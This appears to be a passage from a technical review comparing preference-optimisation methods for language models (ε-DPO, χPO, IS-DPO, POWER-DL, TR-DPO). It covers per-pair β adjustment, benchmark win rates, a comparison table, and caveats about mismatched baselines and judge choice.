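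Training extra policies with slightly different values of β would take far too much compute, so the algorithm estimates them using the exponential formula for the best policy. Under this formula, the best policy for a slightly smaller β lies a little further from the reference policy in the same direction. At each token, the algorithm therefore takes the current policy's scores and adds ε times their difference from the reference policy's scores. For a larger β, it subtracts the same amount. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the estimate requires no extra passes through the model.

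For whole responses, the formula implies

log[π_new(w)/π_new(l)] = log[π(w)/π(l)] + ε × Δ

where π_new is the estimated policy for β/(1 + ε). If Δ is positive, a smaller β separates the responses better, and if Δ is negative, a larger one does. The rule would thus lower β for pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly and raise it for the others. The actual algorithm works token by token, which makes the relation inexact, and it leaves β unchanged when neither direction is clearly better. After each update, the average β over the batch becomes the new starting value. Larger values of ε made both the KL and the benchmark scores rise faster.

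Lee and colleagues found that pairs whose β increased had smaller implicit reward margins on average, as the formula suggests. A larger β strengthens the update for a pair that the policy ranks incorrectly, so ε-DPO trains harder on labels that contradict the policy. POWER-DL does the reverse. The better approach should depend on how many of those labels are wrong, but neither paper tests this directly.

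On UltraFeedback prompts, ε-DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 26.8% to 35.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 40.3% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gains on Arena-Hard were smaller, at 0.9 points for Mistral and 4.1 for Llama. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training or evaluation may account for part of these gains.

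The ε-DPO paper's test of KL is more informative. It plots win rate against KL for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, trained on dialogue data at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, with PairRM, a small comparison model, as the judge. ε-DPO's best policy beat DPO's best policy, which is evidence for a higher peak. The paper also tests TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. TR-DPO reached a higher KL than either method and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. This fits the earlier finding that reference resets help when training against a reward model but make little difference with DPO.

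### Comparing the methods

The table covers the tests described above. "Coverage of one policy" is short for single-policy coverage, as in χPO's guarantee.

| Method | What it penalizes | Guarantee | Largest model | Judge | Result at matched KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Chi-squared and KL divergence | Coverage of one policy, for data from the reference policy | 8 billion | GPT-4o, GPT-4, gold reward model | Used less KL than DPO at equal β, with no test at equal KL against DPO |
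| DPO with supervised term | KL, and low probability of preferred responses | Coverage of one policy, for a convex set of rewards | 8 billion | GPT-4, gold reward model | Less efficient than IS-DPO on summaries |
| IS-DPO | KL, estimated by reweighting the data | Matches the online loss on average if weights have no cap | 3 billion | GPT-4, gold reward model | More efficient than DPO, χPO and the supervised term on summaries |
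| POWER-DL | Low entropy, and low probability of preferred responses | For POWER, coverage of one policy under conditions on the rewards | 8 billion | GPT-4 | Main comparison used benchmark scores |
| ε-DPO | KL, with a separate β for each pair | None for the final reward | 8 billion | GPT-4, PairRM | Better than TR-DPO |

POWER-DL's 49.0% and ε-DPO's 46.4% are hard to compare, even though both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback prompts. Before preference training, that model scored 33.4% in Rashidinejad and Tian's evaluation and 26.0% in the one that Lee and colleagues used. This 7.4-point gap between two measurements of the same model is larger than the 2.6-point difference between the two methods.

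The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In the dialogue test by Nguyen and colleagues, a learned reward model gave DPO with a length correction a win rate of 83.9% and plain DPO 81.8%, but GPT-4 gave them 58.0% and 71.1%. GPT-4 may favor longer answers, or the reward model may have missed something that the correction removed. Without human ratings of the same responses, these scores don't show which policy was better.
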